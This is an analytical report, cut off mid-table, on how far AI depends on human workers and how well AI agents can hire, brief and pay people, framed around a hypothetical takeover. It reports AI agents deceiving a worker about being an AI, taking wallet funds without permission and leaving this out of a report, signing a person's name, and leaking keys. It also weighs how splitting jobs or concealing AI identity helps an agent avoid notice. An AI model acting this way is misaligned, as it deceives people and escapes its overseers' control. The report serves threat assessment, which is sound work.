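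Evidence on robot reliability is mixed. City News Service says the robots at the bearing factory now meet the required standard for time between failures, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Elon Musk still describes reliability as a central obstacle for Tesla's Optimus robot.

Another of Lee's reasons is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge, since the chip shortage makes it profitable to automate the work. She added that more capable AI might also rediscover what it needed by reading, experimenting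 and doing the job badly at first.

Lee admitted that he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, and neither he nor Cotra had data from inside a chip plant. Clara Collier, who moderated, challenged Cotra's first reply by pointing out that AI production relies on many obscure components, whose makers may have much less reason to automate than a leading chip maker. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to cover these cases. Tacit knowledge probably matters less in a takeover that leaves the experts alive, because the AI could keep paying them or ask them how the machines work.

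Lee's last reason is that the work is scattered. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the part of the job that the robots can't. That person can't also cover a logging site or a telephone pole on another continent, so the total stays high even if each site needs very few people.

Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. Suppose 20 million people sustain AI today, one reading of "tens of millions". Automating 95 percent of the work would leave a million people, and automating 99 percent would leave 200,000. The number would fall to 2,000 only if machines did 99.99 percent of the work. This is a good reason to doubt that the number will fall to the thousands soon after robots become useful.

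In reply to a related worry, Binder argues that a few tasks nobody can automate will not stop growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of labor. But in his example everyone is still working, all on the remaining task. An AI economy could become enormous this way and still depend on human workers as much as before.

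### Robots in late 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière found that output was doubling every six months, but warned against relying on this trend because it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

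Output of humanoid robots has kept growing quickly. The market analysts Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The largest producer, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). To match a doubling every six months, the industry would have to ship another 26,000 or so in the last quarter.

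Most of the growth has come from service work in places such as shops and amusement parks. Vedomosti reports that humanoids in factories, warehouses and logistics are still mainly in trials, and that analysts expect faster growth there in the first half of 2027. Tesla has begun producing Optimus on an assembly line, but La Opinión reports that it is keeping this year's units in-house for testing and data collection. Work on the power supply has also started, and Burleigh describes a billion-dollar plan by China's State Grid for about 8,500 robots to inspect and maintain the network.

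Even with very good control software, manufacturers could not build a large robot workforce at once. Denain and Rivière thought that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gearboxes for robot joints currently limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

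Their estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots building robots. The expansion might go faster with AI in charge, but people would still have to make the early robots, so an AI would need more human labor before it could rely on less. Denain and Rivière estimated that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 to operate.

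### AI-directed human labor

Until robots are good enough, AI might get more physical work out of the people already available. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this stage "AI-directed human labor". They expect it to come before fully autonomous robot factories because it requires better thinking but not better machines.

An AI could watch and listen to workers through their phones and advise them in real time. It could use recordings from the phones to improve how a whole factory operates. It could also coordinate many people on a complicated project, changing the plan as each of them finished or fell behind.

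Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get there by multiplying three rough gains:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive. In studies of variation within firms, the best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Organisations become about three times as productive, because AI planning brings ordinary firms closer to the best ones.
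- The number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office work and people move to physical jobs.

These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. A forum version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, says the gain could come within a few years.

Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note, and the middle factor looks especially uncertain. Besides better plans, the best firms may have better equipment or easier products, which an AI could not give to every other firm by sending instructions. They allow for this by using a less extreme comparison for firms than for workers, but a factor of three is still large.

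The last factor adds people, so it doesn't reduce an AI's dependence on them. The other two imply that each person could produce about six times as much. If 20 million people sustain AI today, the same output would then take a little over 3 million. That large reduction would require no new robots, but 3 million is still about a thousand times Cotra's "thousands".

An AI's instructions could change who can do the work even more than how many people it takes. If an AI could guide an untrained person by earpiece through a repair that now takes years to learn, it could replace a skilled technician with almost anyone nearby. Lee's argument about tacit knowledge also applies here, because an AI can pass on only what it knows. A person also needs practice to weld or to work safely on a power line, however good the instructions are.

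### Signs that the number is falling

Cotra would like a map of the whole process of producing AI, showing what people and machines do at each stage and how many people could suddenly die without affecting the AI systems. Researchers could update it every year. She suggested starting with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and with power production.

Lee would watch humanoid robots most closely as an early warning, tracking their number, abilities, cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were doing most of each job and people were still doing the rest. Cotra accepts that humanoids might be special, but would also count specialised machines that took over more of the work.

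An AI's need for people would be easier to judge from how many hours a robot works before a person has to step in, and how many robots one technician can maintain, than from shipments alone. Many of the robots shipped now go to laboratories and amusement parks. For data centers, the equivalent measure is staff per megawatt, including contractors. This figure can fall just because buildings get larger, so comparisons should use sites of similar size. Changes in the time it takes to train a new grid or chip-plant worker would show whether AI direction was making skilled people easier to replace.

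The most direct evidence would come from removing people and seeing what still works. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a milestone called "adequacy", when removing every human from a sector no longer stops its output completely. She calls the next milestone "parity", when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, but expects chip and power production to reach it later, after AI has spread to enough sites and has enough machines to operate. A company could test for adequacy on a small scale by leaving a plant to run without staff or outside contractors, and recording how long it lasted and why someone had to go back in.

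## How well AI systems can hire and manage people today

The server room in the earlier example would take 11 people in its first year. To use their labor, an AI would have to run a small project with strangers, which takes five abilities: obtaining funds, finding suitable workers, briefing them, checking their results, and paying them and handling whatever goes wrong. An agent may have only some of these. If it writes excellent job adverts but can't pay anyone, it will get nothing done. If it has plenty of money but can't check results, it could lose it all to people who send photographs of work they never did.

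Few researchers have directly tested how well AI systems can hire and manage people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, describes AI agents' hiring of people through online labor platforms as under-researched. Most of the evidence comes from company experiments, press reports and tests designed to measure something else, and in nearly all of these cases people did part of the work.

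The grade for each ability should reflect how much people helped the AI systems. Evidence is strong if AI systems have shown the ability many times, without help, and with real workers or real money. It is moderate if they had some help or easy conditions, and weak if people did the important parts or there are very few cases.

### The TaskRabbit test

The most famous case of an AI hiring a person comes from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. It needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do one-off tasks. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

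According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers suggested that GPT-4 hire someone. They also gave the model a budget and a TaskRabbit login, and a helper carried out its commands by hand because it could not use a browser. Early news reports had given the impression that GPT-4 thought of hiring someone by itself.

People therefore supplied the funds, chose the platform and operated it. GPT-4 contributed only the conversation, in which it explained the task and invented an excuse when the worker became suspicious. It hardly needed to check the result, since getting past the CAPTCHA would confirm that the worker had solved it. The task also involved no physical work. *AI Finds A Way* describes the model as fully capable of getting people to do things for it, but one short exchange about a CAPTCHA is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

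The test is now mainly of historical interest, because agents no longer need a person to click for them. Its most useful lesson, which still applies, is that a report that an AI "hired a human" means little unless the reader knows who had the idea, who owned the account and who paid.

### Obtaining funds

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. It covers four areas: obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. In 15 of the 20 families of tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had the same chance in nine families.

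Models could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks, in which a bank, platform or supplier verifies who a customer is and whether the customer's business makes sense. The institute later reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. These tests took place in controlled environments and covered separate parts of the job, so a model could score well and still be unable to earn enough to cover its own costs.

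Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that did best on RepliBench, lost money running a small shop in 2025. Its developer, Anthropic, put it in charge of the shop, in the company's office, for an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money partly because it sold items below cost and let staff talk it into discounts.

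Anthropic concluded that the first version of the agent had probably lacked the right tools for running a business. In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, it used newer models and gave the agent better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The early failure was therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do a few months later, although people had to work out what was missing and supply it.

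Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes a more recent agent, Cass, which had to find its own customers. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card. Cass designed a mug with a programmer joke on it and opened an online shop without anyone showing it how. The team then said they would switch it off and erase its memory if it had sold nothing by nine the next morning. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the mug to the Science Museum, but sold nothing. Most people would probably also have failed to make a sale in one night.

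Cass also had trouble spending money. When its makers asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it found a good price but could not get past the seller's anti-bot checks, and the attempt cost more than $100 in AI usage.

Agents can also ask for money. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports that one wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord asking for funds to keep it running. More worryingly, a misaligned agent might use an account that a company had already given it for ordinary business. It would then have money without having to find customers or donors.

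There is moderate evidence that agents can manage money that people give them, but weak evidence that they can earn enough to hire anyone.

### Finding a worker

RentAHuman, the site where AI agents can hire people, has provided the largest public trial of the second ability. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it at the start of February 2026. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search for people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them or post a "bounty", a paid task that people apply for (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*).

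This lets agents avoid the kind of bot check that stopped Cass, which they may face on sites built for human customers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of 303 postings on the site, argues that attackers used to have to recruit accomplices through slow, risky channels such as dark-web forums, and that a marketplace open to software makes recruiting much easier.

The first tasks were small and often promotional. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an AI called Symbient offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI was paying them. Another listing was for collecting a registered package from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

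People signed up in large numbers anyway. The site claimed about 392,000 sign-ups by 11 February, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* found more than 800,000 profiles on display in September, and RentAHuman's home page gave a figure of over 787,000 on 3 December.

| Date in 2026 | People or profiles claimed | Reported by |
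|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | 10,000 | The Decoder |
| 11 February | 392,000 | Teletica |
| Mid-February | 539,000 | *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* |
| 11 March | Over 590,000 | Becher |
| September | Over 800,000 | Clubic |
| 3 December | Over 787,000 | RentAHuman |

All of these numbers come from the site, and CzechCrunch's *Umělá inteligence si najímá lidi, jejími zaměstnanci chtějí být i Češi* warned that nobody could verify such figures independently. The December number is lower than the September one, so either people left or the site changed what it counts. A profile also doesn't mean that someone is ready to start work. Teletica cites Gizmodo's finding that in the first weeks only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to be paid.

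Paid work was scarce. In March there were about 50 registered people for every open bounty, and Tani told Becher that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than 1% of registered people had done one.

Reporters who looked for work on RentAHuman earned nothing. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes one reporter's failure to earn a cent. Becher recounts that the Wired journalist Reece Rogers cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing. Both accounts probably describe the same two days, since Ars Technica often republishes Wired articles. TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA* reports 29 profile views and no accepted applications. On the day of writing, the site had added eight listings in the previous 24 hours.

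Little had changed by the autumn. In *Hire a human*, a report for El País, Pérez Colomé (2026) calls the site's success symbolic for now. According to iProfesional's retelling of his findings, *Cómo funciona la plataforma que alquila personas a la IA*, he spoke to four people who offered their services there, none of whom had received a job from an AI and one of whom had accumulated three dollars.

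It is also unclear how many customers are AI systems. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings and found 676 (87 percent) labeled as posted by a human, 72 by an AI agent or bot, and 31 by something else. Users choose these labels themselves, and YeckehZaare warned that public data can't confirm them. Liteplo agreed that people who manage or use agents usually post the tasks. Some of the AI listings were not real jobs. TV BUS found several from Claude that were described as tests, with instructions not to apply.

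The reporters in these accounts were looking for work and found a shortage of customers. The accounts are often read as showing that AI can't hire people, but such a shortage helps anyone who wants to hire. According to CzechCrunch, more than 7,500 people applied when a man offered $10 on his agent's behalf for a five-second video of a waving hand.

Numbers like that are less useful when the job is at a particular address. People can wave at a phone camera from anywhere, but collecting a package requires someone nearby, and Teletica mentions a $40 pickup in San Francisco that stayed open for days. An agent setting up a server room would need a qualified electrician within driving distance, and would probably do better to phone a local firm.

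There is moderate evidence that AI systems can hire and manage people. It is easy to find people willing to do simple tasks, and an AI agent can search for them without help. But few of the completed jobs clearly came from an AI, and even fewer came from an AI that had decided on its own that it needed someone.

### Briefing people and checking their work

Writing instructions is the part of hiring closest to what language models already do well. Some listings on RentAHuman were precise enough to follow without further questions. CzechCrunch describes one in which an agent called Clawdia offered $25 for someone to deliver a cold Pepsi to a named person at a bar in Barcelona at 7:30 p.m.

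Workers may accept a task without being told what it is for. iProfesional reported that someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the listing gave no reason. Its report does not establish whether an AI placed the order.

Claudius had an easier time than an agent hiring strangers would. Anthropic's instructions explained that staff at Andon Labs, the company that helped run Project Vend, could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free. Claudius's email tool did not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing. The agent could therefore send vague requests to people who already understood the experiment and wanted it to work, while an electrician who had never heard of the project would need much better instructions.

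Briefing a worker is hardest when the agent doesn't know what it has left out. A delivery driver may arrive to find a locked gate, or an electrician may discover that the building's supply can't take the load. A human manager on the spot would notice, but an agent has to rely on the worker to report the problem and then understand it from a message or photograph. The evidence that AI systems can brief workers is moderate for short errands and weak for skilled installation.

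On RentAHuman, the customer states what proof of the work is required, the worker sends it, and the customer reviews it before releasing the payment. Becher describes the usual proof as a photo with a verified time or location, which the agent can examine itself. There is little evidence of how well agents carry out this procedure. A photo can show that someone held up a sign but not that they did so for the full hour, and it can't show that an electrical connection behind a panel is safe.

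Work in a server room is easier for an AI agent to verify, because the agent can detect many of the results over the network. A server that appears on the network has power and a working connection, whatever the photos show. The agent could therefore check each server's mounting and wiring without trusting anyone. It would learn less about a loose cable that might fail next month, or a visitor the technician had let in.

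Agents also sometimes lose track of what has happened. Anthropic reported that during the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. An agent that invents a conversation with a worker may also treat work as finished when nobody has started it.

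The evidence that AI agents can check the work of people they hire is weak. A good test would include some workers told to cut corners or send old photos, and count how many the agent caught.

### Paying and handling trouble

Software can now pay people fairly easily. RentAHuman holds the customer's money in escrow with a third party until the customer approves the work, then releases it to the worker. Clubic reports that the site adds an 18 percent fee. An agent needs a funded account, and the site's terms make the person or company behind the agent responsible for what it does. The evidence that AI systems can handle routine payments is moderate, since people usually supply the account.

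Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo told El País that he was never paid for some tasks he did on RentAHuman and was paid for others only after insisting, iProfesional reports. According to Becher, the site's founders were fixing payment errors by hand in March. An agent that relies on such a site also relies on the site's human staff to keep workers satisfied.

Hiring people also involves bargaining over pay. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained with each other for a week to buy and sell employees' belongings, with $100 each to spend. Because the agents traded only goods, and only with other AI systems, the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would handle a technician who raises his price halfway through the job.

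There are many examples of agents handling problems badly. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and the company's founders discussed one run on the podcast Latent Space. Claude had decided to close the business, and when a fee of $2 a day continued, it treated the charge as a crime and tried to call the FBI. A contractor's ordinary invoice could set off a similar reaction, and if a misaligned agent really could call the police, it would draw their attention to itself.

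In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic found that the AI agent Claudius had poor judgment about employing people. After an employee reported a shoplifter, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Nobody had authorised Claudius to hire anyone. The episode is minor, but it is a real case of an agent trying to recruit someone on its own initiative.

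People can also take advantage of an agent. According to Latent Space, a human briefly became chief executive of the Project Vend business through a manipulated election. In another case, Fry used a second phone number to join the agent Cass's group chat as an engineer called George. The team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with George. George then claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. The publication Human Resources Director reports that Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

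A dishonest worker could try to cheat an AI agent without knowing anything about AI. He could falsely claim that the job had taken twice as long, or that the last payment had never arrived. If an AI employed 11 people, any of them could try this. There is only weak evidence that agents can handle trouble, and much of the existing evidence suggests that they can't yet do so reliably.

### Agents that acted without permission

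A takeover scenario also requires an agent to do things that nobody approved. OpenAI disclosed a relevant case in October 2026, described in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). On 26 June, an internal model had the task of updating a cryptocurrency trading app and running its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Running code there requires a fee in test tokens, which have little real value.

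An OpenAI research agent needed test Ethereum to pay a fee in a coding task, but OpenAI had "supplied no funded wallet" and had not given it permission to spend from one it found, according to the report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model first tried to get free tokens from developer services. When that failed, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which are sets of words that give control of a wallet. It found one wallet with enough to pay the fee and used it.

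The model's logs show that it considered whether this was allowed and decided that it was, because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It then left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, three months later, during an audit of earlier runs.

Nobody helped the model find this money or suggested that it look, so the incident is good evidence that an agent will sometimes take funds to finish a task. It is poor evidence that an agent could pay for labor, because the model took test tokens, which can't be used to pay workers. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* relays the point that the model would have taken real ether on Ethereum's main network. That is true, but real money seldom stays long in a wallet that anyone can open, so an agent looking for it would probably need a harder kind of theft.

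The delay may matter more to defenders than the amount, because the one-off tasks in the server-room example take 132 hours of labor and an agent could finish them well within three months. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover all model activity and to alert security staff if a model goes online without permission.

Another agent, ColonistOne, asked people for help by email. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* interviews the agent and its operator, Jack Parnell, a software developer in England who set it up in February 2026 to promote a social media site for AI agents. Between June and early September, ColonistOne sent 2,150 emails, almost all to researchers. Each began with a problem in the agent's own work and asked whether the agent had reinvented a known result and, if so, what it should read.

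About 60 researchers, just under 3 percent, replied. Some engaged with the questions, while others were angry or told the agent not to write again. One professor complained to Parnell, and the agent emailed the professor to criticise this "escalation strategy".

Parnell had not expected the emails, but he had given the agent an email address and let it continue because he wanted it to have "creative autonomy". The agent went beyond its original task with Parnell's knowledge, so this was not unauthorised in the way that the wallet theft was. The agent also told people that it was an AI and offered them no money.

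The case does show that an agent can approach people cheaply. Parnell pays $80 to $100 a month to run ColonistOne. If all of its costs over those three months went on the emails, each reply cost about $4 or $5. At that price, a low response rate is not much of an obstacle, although an agent trying to avoid attention would have good reason not to email 2,000 strangers.

Cass overstepped in a smaller way. Its makers asked it to report a pothole, and after filing the complaint it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name without asking. All three agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. None hired anyone, and none was trying to escape its makers' control. But an AI that needed to rent a room would benefit from being willing to use a real person's name without permission.

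### Long projects with several workers

Andon Labs has moved on from the office fridge to real cafes and stores. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of the company's founders, describes this progress, starting from a simulated vending machine. The Latent Space interview covers Andon Market, a physical shop that the company describes as run by AI. Shops like this employ people, so an agent could direct the same workers over weeks or months. They are the closest thing so far to an AI managing a lasting workforce.

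They are also much easier than a secret project. A registered company backs the AI, so a landlord, a bank or a worker with a complaint can speak to a person. The staff work in one place and soon learn its routines, so they can fill gaps in their instructions. An agent that hired a different stranger for each step would have to explain everything each time.

A project also depends on every one of its steps succeeding. The server room needs five kinds of one-off work. If the agent got each one right 90 percent of the time and could not try again, the installation would succeed about 59 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, that falls to about 33 percent.

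If the agent could retry each failed step once, with the same 90 percent chance of success, the installation would succeed far more often, about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that a failure does no lasting harm and that the agent notices it, but checking is one of the agent's weakest abilities. Each retry also costs more money and involves another person who might ask questions. An agent with fairly poor skills could therefore manage if it had a large budget and no deadline, but not if it were in a hurry.

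Memory is another difficulty. ColonistOne keeps about 460 notes, but the detailed logs of its sessions disappear after 30 days. When Hindustan Times asked why the agent had stopped sending emails, it could not say, because the logs from that week were gone. An AI manager with the same problem might forget which contractor had the spare key or what it had promised to pay him. Better notes would help, and an agent could use one of the many existing project-tracking systems. ColonistOne also runs only when Parnell starts a session. An unauthorised agent would have to keep itself running for the whole project.

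Adding a second AI as supervisor has had mixed results. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to keep it focused on profit. Seymour Cash approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They shared many weaknesses, so neither was good at catching the other's mistakes.

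AI systems have placed single orders with strangers and have managed staff for a company that supports them. In no case described here did an agent recruit several strangers and coordinate their work over weeks without a human sponsor. Researchers could test this harmlessly and fairly cheaply by giving an agent a fixed budget and a month to fit out an empty room, using contractors it found itself, and recording each time a person had to step in. Repeating the test with each new model would show how quickly that number was falling.

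## Whether hired workers would notice, refuse or report

Each person an AI hires could become suspicious and raise the alarm. How much protection this gives depends on four separate events:

- The worker notices something odd about the job.
- The worker suspects that the customer is an AI.
- The worker refuses the job or stops partway through.
- The worker tells someone who can act, such as the police, the platform or the AI's developer.

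Workers who notice something odd often don't refuse the job, and those who refuse often don't report it. For example, a TaskRabbit worker suspected that GPT-4 was a robot and asked whether it was, but accepted its excuse and did the job.

### Noticing something odd

In September 2010, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011, *It's All About The Benjamins*) offered workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, money to download a program and run it for an hour. They did not say what the program did, and the download came from a website with no visible link to their university. Security experts tell everyone not to run unknown programs like this. The researchers posted the task again each week at higher pay.

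| Payment | People who viewed the task | People who ran the program | Share who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

Some of the people who didn't run the program may have just thought it too much trouble, rather than being suspicious, so the study is more informative about those who did run it. In a survey of 513 of them, about 70 percent understood that running unknown programs from the site was dangerous. Those paid 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher than those paid less, so better pay had attracted more cautious people. For half of the downloads, newer versions of Windows warned that the program wanted full control of the computer, but the warning made no measurable difference.

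The workers also discussed the task on their forums. They rated it as legitimate because it paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag the program, though neither fact showed that it was safe. One worker wrongly believed that the program was probing networks for weaknesses and was happy to take the money anyway.

All the workers had to click through a consent form saying the task was part of a research study, which may have reassured them. Christin and colleagues rightly replied that a criminal could have used a fake form, but the results still partly measure trust in researchers. The main risk was also to the workers' own computers, and people may be either more or less careful when the risk is to strangers.

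### Jobs divided into parts

Workers have a harder time noticing a problem when each sees only a small part of a project. In the server-room example, the movers are asked to move boxes, the electrician to add power, and the network technician to set up a connection, all of which lawful customers request every day.

A worker who sees only one of the five installation jobs has much less evidence that an AI is involved than someone who sees all five. Suppose that one in 100,000 orders of this general type comes from an AI acting without permission, and that each job has one feature, such as a customer who never appears in person, that is three times as common in those orders as in ordinary ones. If the features are independent, someone who saw all five should multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, which raises them to about 1 in 400. A worker who saw only one should put the odds at about 1 in 33,000.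 Even someone who saw all five would have little reason to call the police, because AI orders of this kind would be so rare to begin with.

Some tasks look wrong even in isolation because they require the worker to be plainly dishonest. In one part of *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), an experiment at the University of Palermo, a professor asked students to support a false complaint against a colleague who threatened his career. Only five in a group of about a hundred agreed. A request to lie to a landlord or get past a guard would be similarly hard to disguise.

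Seeing another person harmed can also make people stop following instructions. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (*Defying Unjust Authority*, 2010) told participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a test. Only 30 percent made all 15.

Other tasks look wrong only to an expert. A chemist might recognise a dangerous combination of materials that a courier would carry without suspicion. Workers who assemble the parts or repeatedly return to repair them also see more than someone who makes a single delivery. Training experts, assemblers and repairers to recognise an odd job would probably help more than training couriers.

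### Telling an AI from a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how well people can recognise an AI in a text conversation. The study involved 284 people and 1,023 games. In each game, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to act like a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36 percent of the time without that persona.

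A hired worker is in a worse position to spot an AI than these judges, who knew that one of their two partners was an AI and whose only task was to identify it. The judges mostly made small talk, which was not very effective. Those who did best said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, and a technician is unlikely to try either on a customer. But a job can last much longer than the judges' five minutes, which gives the AI more chances to make a mistake.

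A worker may have a better chance of noticing an AI on a phone call. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges listened to recorded dialogues and decided whether a machine was taking part. They were correct about 73 percent of the time. But they knew to listen for a machine, which a hired worker may not, and speech systems are improving.

In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), several AI models and a commercial detector, GPTZero, were better than human judges at recognising AI in written conversations, although giving the AI a persona made it harder for the human judges and two of the best models to recognise. A platform that can scan all of a customer's messages may therefore be better placed than the worker who receives them to suspect that the customer is an AI.

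Workers may also not worry if they suspect that a customer is an AI. People who sign up to RentAHuman expect AI customers, and electricians will have less reason to find them strange as more companies let agents book repairs. Workers should worry if no responsible person approved the order, but that is much harder to tell from a conversation than whether the customer is an AI.

### Obedience to AI supervisors

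If workers know their boss is an AI, they seem somewhat less willing to follow an unfair order. Researchers tested this in four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to cut a single parent's salary by up to $5,000. After they proposed a figure, a supervisor told them to cut $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. The supervisor was a human for some participants and an AI program called CompNet for others.

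The researchers measured how far people moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's. Someone who went from $1,000 to $2,000, for example, would have moved 32 percent of the way. On average, people moved 31 percent of the way when the supervisor was human and 24 percent when it was an AI. In the last experiment, where participants thought they were setting a real partner's bonus, the averages were 40 and 29 percent.

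When the researchers gave the AI a human voice and described it as able to feel emotions, people followed its instructions no more closely than a cruder program's. They also followed a human described as lacking empathy and foresight no more closely than an AI. Their reluctance to obey may have less to do with machines than with bosses who seem unable to understand what they are asking.

These differences are modest, and people moved towards the unfair figure under both kinds of supervisor. Workers' lower willingness to follow an AI also protects nobody if they think the customer is human, so an AI giving an unpleasant order has a reason to hide that it is an AI.

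Experiments with robots in the room have had mixed results. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland gave people the tedious job of changing file extensions, supervised by either a robot or a person. Under the robot, obedience was 63 percent and people changed an average of 224 files, compared with 75 percent and 355 files under the person. The university's 2025 summary of the study gives no sample size, so it is hard to say how much of the gap in obedience could be due to chance.

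An earlier experiment found that people obeyed a robot as often as a professor. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated a milder version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s study, in which an authority figure tells participants to give another person electric shocks that they don't know are fake. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten buttons when a robot gave the orders, as did 18 of 20 when a professor gave them. With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the one in the file task.

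Participants in both robot studies came to a university laboratory, a setting that gives authority to whoever is in charge. An AI that hires someone by message would have to rely more on the pay it offers and on the job seeming normal.

### Refusing and reporting

*To defy or not to defy* (2012) describes an experiment that measured refusal and reporting separately. An experimenter at VU University in Amsterdam told 149 students that he wanted to repeat a study in which isolated volunteers had panicked and hallucinated. He asked each student to persuade friends to take part by writing an enthusiastic message that didn't mention the dangers. He then left the student alone with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting him anonymously to a research committee.

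Of the 149 students, 114 wrote the message and did not report him, 21 refused without reporting him, and 14 reported him. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, so in total 83 percent of the students did what he asked. Reporting was unusually easy because the forms were in the room, whereas a worker with doubts about a customer would first have to work out whom to tell.

When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, 64.5 percent said they would report the experimenter and only 3.6 percent said they would obey him. Surveys that ask workers whether they would help a dangerous AI therefore deserve little weight.

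The Palermo experiment, with 600 participants, used a similar request to look for conditions that make refusal more likely. *On the dynamics of disobedience* reports that students refused more often when they sat with others who refused, when the experimenter added a second demand, and when they had just refused someone else. A crew working in the same room might encourage each other to walk out, but someone doing an errand alone has no colleague to follow.

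### A worked example

The server room needs 11 workers in its first year. The table gives assumed probabilities for one worker, each conditional on the events above it. The first probability is a guess, and the others are loosely based on the experiments.

| Event | Assumed probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notices something odd | 20% | A guess for ordinary installation work |
| Suspects an AI | 25% | Jones and Bergen's judges identified GPT-4.5 with a persona in 27% of games |
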